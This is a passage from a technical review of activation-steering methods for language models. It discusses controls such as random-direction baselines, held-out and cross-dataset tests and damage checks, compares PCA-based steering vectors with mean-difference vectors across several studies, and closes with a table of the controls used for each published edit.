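The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to change behaviour. An edit that activates a dormant direction may still be useful, but it gives later layers values they do not normally receive, so its success on one set of inputs is weaker evidence that it will work on another.

Makelov and colleagues recommend editing the residual stream, because information from earlier parts of the model cannot bypass it at the same token position. PAS and the hiring edit by Karvonen and Marks both edit the residual stream. ROBIN edits attention heads, and a matrix then maps each head's 64 numbers to 768, so every direction in those 64 numbers normally affects the result. The failure found in the feed-forward layer is therefore unlikely to affect these three edits in the same form, though part of each change could still have no effect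 on later layers.

### Random directions of the same size

A large enough push in any direction could change a model's output just by disturbing the model. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested whether this explains why some edits switch the language in which a model replies.

For each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Srivastav computed 150 principal components, which are directions of high variance, from 20,000 pairs of translated sentences. Srivastav then used the language labels to choose the component that best separated the two languages. The edit moves each activation along this component by a multiple of the average distance between the languages.

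With a push along the axis at layer 18 of Qwen, using a multiple of 5, English prompts produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese. Pushes of the same length in random directions produced 2.7%. Pushing the opposite way along the axis cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random pushes cut it only to 86.6%. The contrast was weaker in Llama, where random pushes in late layers also caused some drift between languages.

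These controls rule out a general disturbance of that size as the cause of the effect, at least in Qwen. But random directions are a weak baseline, because each holds on average only 1/2,048 of the variance in these models. Pushing by the same amount along a leading component that does not separate the languages would be a stricter control.

Removing the axis in early and middle layers of Qwen left the share of Chinese at 89%, although pushing along it towards English worked well in the middle layers. Removal had a large effect only at the last layer, where it cut the share to 17.6%. Pushing along a direction can evidently change the language even when the direction isn't needed to maintain it, perhaps because later layers recover the language from other information.

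### Held-out questions and graded strength

An edit may also fit details of the examples used to find it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, guarded against this by testing on 617 held-out questions from TruthfulQA. Their direction is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates correct answers from incorrect ones, but the same controls would work for a principal component.

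Adding multiples of this learned vector, from −5 to +5, to the residual stream of Qwen2-7B-Instruct changed the model's error rate. The rate fell steadily from 61% at −5 to 52% at +5, and was 56% without the edit. The full range was 9.1 points, compared with 0.8 points for a random direction and 0.3 for one perpendicular to the learned direction.

Testing both signs helps to rule out damage as the explanation, because a damaged model should make more mistakes at both ends, and here one end had fewer. A steady response over many strengths also makes it less likely that one lucky setting produced the result. Neither test shows that the direction matters, because scaling the entire activation could also have a steady effect, and PAS was not compared with that control.

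The perpendicular control adds little to the random control. Qwen2-7B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so a random vector is already almost perpendicular to the learned vector.

The effect is also modest, ranging from 2.8 to 10.0 points across six models. With 617 questions, each error rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a difference of 9.1 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest effect could be noise.

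### New datasets

Held-out questions from the same dataset can share its format and peculiarities. When Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on three other question sets, the average AUC was between 0.39 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. On HaluEval, the AUC was between 0.18 and 0.47. A classifier trained on HaluEval reached 0.99 there, so the information was present, but in a different direction from the one learned on TruthfulQA. The absolute cosine between the two directions was only 0.08.

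Scores below chance suggest that a direction pointing towards correct answers in one format may point towards incorrect ones in another, so editing along it could be risky. Cho and colleagues did not test whether the edit itself transfers between datasets, so it is unclear whether it would do harm.

Training on several datasets together usually improved detection on datasets left out of training. The average AUC on these datasets rose from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B, but stayed at about 0.50 for GPT-2. Someone computing difference components could likewise pool pairs from several sources.

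### Damage that the main score misses

An edit can reach its target by breaking the model, as with the fairness scores that Alam examined. To check for this, Srivastav measured how much the edited text repeats itself. With a multiple of 3 at layer 17, Qwen's output was 94.9% Chinese, with a repetition rate of only 0.043. Stronger edits at the last layer caused repetitive loops.

A steered answer can have little repetition and still not make sense. One example seems to contradict Srivastav's description of the steered text as preserving meaning. Given a sentence about a doctor's caution over diabetes research, the unedited model generated a discussion of the doctor's statement. When steered towards Spanish, it instead generated text expressing hope that "the information" would help with the user's research, and a question about what the query was about.

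*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. A language model judges each answer and counts it as a success only if it shows the target behaviour and is readable. An answer that just repeats "cat" therefore fails even when the target behaviour is mentioning cats. The judge agreed with independent labels on 87% of a sample.

Checking whether a model's answers are readable does not test its knowledge or reasoning. Karvonen and Marks tested these for the hiring edit using MMLU, and Qiu and colleagues did so for SEA using five ability tests. Both groups found losses that fluent answers could have hidden.

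### Variance and differences between groups

These controls can show that a direction works, but not that PCA was a good way to find it. Suppose two equally large groups of activations have the same spread, and their means lie a distance $\delta$ apart along the unit direction $m$. If $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance within each group, the covariance of all the activations is

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_w + \frac{\delta^2}{4}\, m m^\top$$

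With a distance of 4 between the means and a variance of 1 within each group, the total variance along $m$ is 5. If the topic of the text varies along a perpendicular direction with a variance of 9, PCA ranks the topic first. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's gives $m$ regardless of the topic.

Cho and colleagues' results on detecting correct answers fit this. Features computed without labels reached an AUC of 0.51 to 0.62, while the plain difference between group means reached 0.72 to 0.91. Choosing a few directions by their covariance with the labels raised the AUC by another 0.06 on average. All 11 models did best with between 2 and 8 such directions, and adding more lowered the AUC. In GPT-2, the AUC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32.

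A direction that detects a property well may not be the best one to edit, so methods must be compared on steering separately. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests detection and steering on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods it compares include mean differences, principal components and *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction that can serve as a steering vector.

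In *AxBench*, mean differences were among the best methods for detecting concepts. They also steered better than features from sparse autoencoders, which steered better than principal components. None of the three steered nearly as well as asking for the concept in the prompt.

### A study in which difference components steered best

Ye and colleagues reached a different ranking when they compared five ways of building a steering vector: the mean of activations from prompts that call for the behaviour, the mean difference from neutral prompts, the first principal component of the activations, the first principal component of the centred differences, and sparse-autoencoder features. The first principal component of the centred differences steered best overall.

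In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues changed what they subtracted. Each prompt contained an instruction, three examples and an unfinished answer, such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", which the model should continue by mentioning a dog. They subtracted either the activation for a similar neutral prompt or the activation for the last question and the unfinished answer alone, which they call *tail subtraction* because it removes everything that comes from the end of the prompt itself.

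The table gives the percentage of successful answers for a vector based on the mean and one based on the first principal component.

| Subtracted activation | Gemma-2-9B, mean | Gemma-2-9B, component | Llama-3.1-8B, mean | Llama-3.1-8B, component | Qwen2.5-7B, mean | Qwen2.5-7B, component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 61.3 | 16.8 | 22.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Neutral prompt | 60.1 | 76.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
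| End of the prompt | 86.3 | 86.2 | 54.6 | 59.0 | 72.5 | 77.0 |

Averaged over the three models, the component outperforms the mean by 16 points in the first row, 12 in the second and 3 in the third. Better subtraction raised the mean's success rate from 29% to 71%, so the choice of activations mattered much more than the choice between a mean and a component. PCA helped most when the activations still contained a lot of information unrelated to the target.

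### Why the two rankings may differ

The conflict is partly resolved by comparing the same constructions. The principal components in *AxBench* come from texts that contain the concept, without subtracting texts that lack it. In the table, the equivalent comparison is between the component in the first row and the mean difference in the second. The mean difference scores clearly higher on Llama and Qwen and about a point lower on Gemma, averaging 51% against 45%. The two studies therefore mostly agree on this comparison, and the result that favours PCA involves components of *differences*.

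The choice of token could explain much of the rest. *AxBench* collects activations from text in which the concept already appears, whereas Ye and colleagues' best vectors come from the last token before the model produces the behaviour. In their broader comparison of sources, vectors from the end of a prompt succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over an answer that already showed the behaviour.

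The gap was also clear for tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. The model has to compute the opposite of "big" just before it outputs "small", but not afterwards, so an activation recorded after the answer may represent "small" without helping the model find the opposite of another word. Later tokens still help with a style, such as using many emojis, because the model has to maintain the style as it writes.

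Recording the last token before an answer could also favour PCA. Some prompts probably prepare the model for the behaviour more strongly than others, so the differences would vary along the target direction even after centring removes their mean. Across the tokens of a finished text, the largest variation is more likely to come from its words and topic. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

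The tasks and the scoring differ as well. *AxBench* covers hundreds of concepts, many of them narrow, and its scores also depend on whether the answer follows the user's instruction. Ye and colleagues used 11 everyday things, 7 styles, refusal and nonsense as targets, and did not require the steered answer to address the question. Their overall score weights these four groups equally, so refusal and nonsense, with one target each, make up half of it. A method that does well on those two could therefore lead the ranking.

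The reported results are also the best found over a range of layers and strengths. A separate check chose the layer and strength on one set of questions and tested them on another. It confirmed that edits based on activations from the end of the prompt beat those based on activations from finished answers by 20 to 29 points. But it did not compare principal components with means, so the size of PCA's lead is less certain.

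Ye and colleagues found further evidence for the difference components when they subtracted one from steering vectors that came from prompts with finished answers. The success rate fell from 52.1% to 30.5% on Gemma, from 23.1% to 14.9% on Llama and from 52.7% to 33.4% on Qwen, so part of the vectors' effect evidently came from that direction. A better control than a random direction would be one that overlaps with the vectors just as much but has no known link to the behaviour. A random direction would overlap so little that subtracting it would change almost nothing.

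### Agreement among differences predicts reliability

A single direction, however it is found, can only work well if different examples need roughly the same change. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests this on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and directions computed as ordinary mean differences.

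Two measurements that can be computed before running the edited model predicted which behaviours the vectors could steer reliably. One is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector, which is high if they point the same way. The other is how well the two groups of activations separate along that vector.

The choice of prompts mattered less. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others.

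The finding on separation seems to conflict with *What Can We Actually Steer?*, where the distance between the groups did not predict success. The choice of measure may matter, because a distance of 4 separates two groups well if each has a standard deviation of 1, but poorly if the standard deviation is 10.

How closely the differences agree also affects the choice between their mean and a principal component. If all the differences have the same length and their average cosine with the mean difference is $R$, the mean accounts for a share $R^2$ of their total squared length. The first uncentred component accounts for at least as much. Centring removes the mean's share and leaves $1 - R^2$.

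| Average cosine $R$ | Share along the mean difference | Share left after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 91% |

With an average cosine of 0.9, the mean difference and the first uncentred component point in nearly the same direction, so the choice between them matters little. The direction from centred PCA would have to come from the remaining 19%, which may reflect the wording of individual prompts. Ye and colleagues' centred components may have worked so well with only 16 prompts per target because the differences varied in size along the shared direction.

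### Controls used for each edit

The table lists the main checks for each edit, and a dash means the main results include none. Of the edits built from principal or difference components, only the language axis is compared with random directions of matched size.

| Edit | Random control | New material | Settings varied | Damage check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues | For the components only | Crowd-rated analogies | Softer removal | Similarity and analogy benchmarks |
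| ResiDual, Basile and colleagues | — | New images from each task | Learned weights | — |
| Head Pursuit | Heads from the same layers | Toxic words not on the list | Multiplier | Caption quality |
| Locate-Then-Correct, Yeo and colleagues | Heads | CounterAnimal, with little gain | — | Average accuracy |
| SPD, Zhao and colleagues | — | Other photographs and captions | Number of directions | Task accuracy |
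| Caption components, Saini and colleagues | — | Several benchmarks | Number of components, layer | MMBench |
| ROBIN, Jahan | — | StereoSet, with no clear gain | Number of heads and directions | WikiText-2 |
| Hiring edit, Karvonen and Marks | — | Real résumés | — | MMLU |
| Conceptors, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues | — | 500 new prompts | Strength, aperture, layer | Answer length |
| SEA, Qiu and colleagues | Swapped examples instead | TruthfulQA | — | Five ability tests |
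| PAS, Chen and colleagues | — | OpinionQA and ELEPHANT | Six strengths | MATH, with a user's suggestion |
| Language axis, Srivastav | Directions of equal size | Different sentence collection | Strength, layer | Repetition |
| Correctness direction, Cho and colleagues | Random and perpendicular directions | Held-out questions | Strength, both signs | — |
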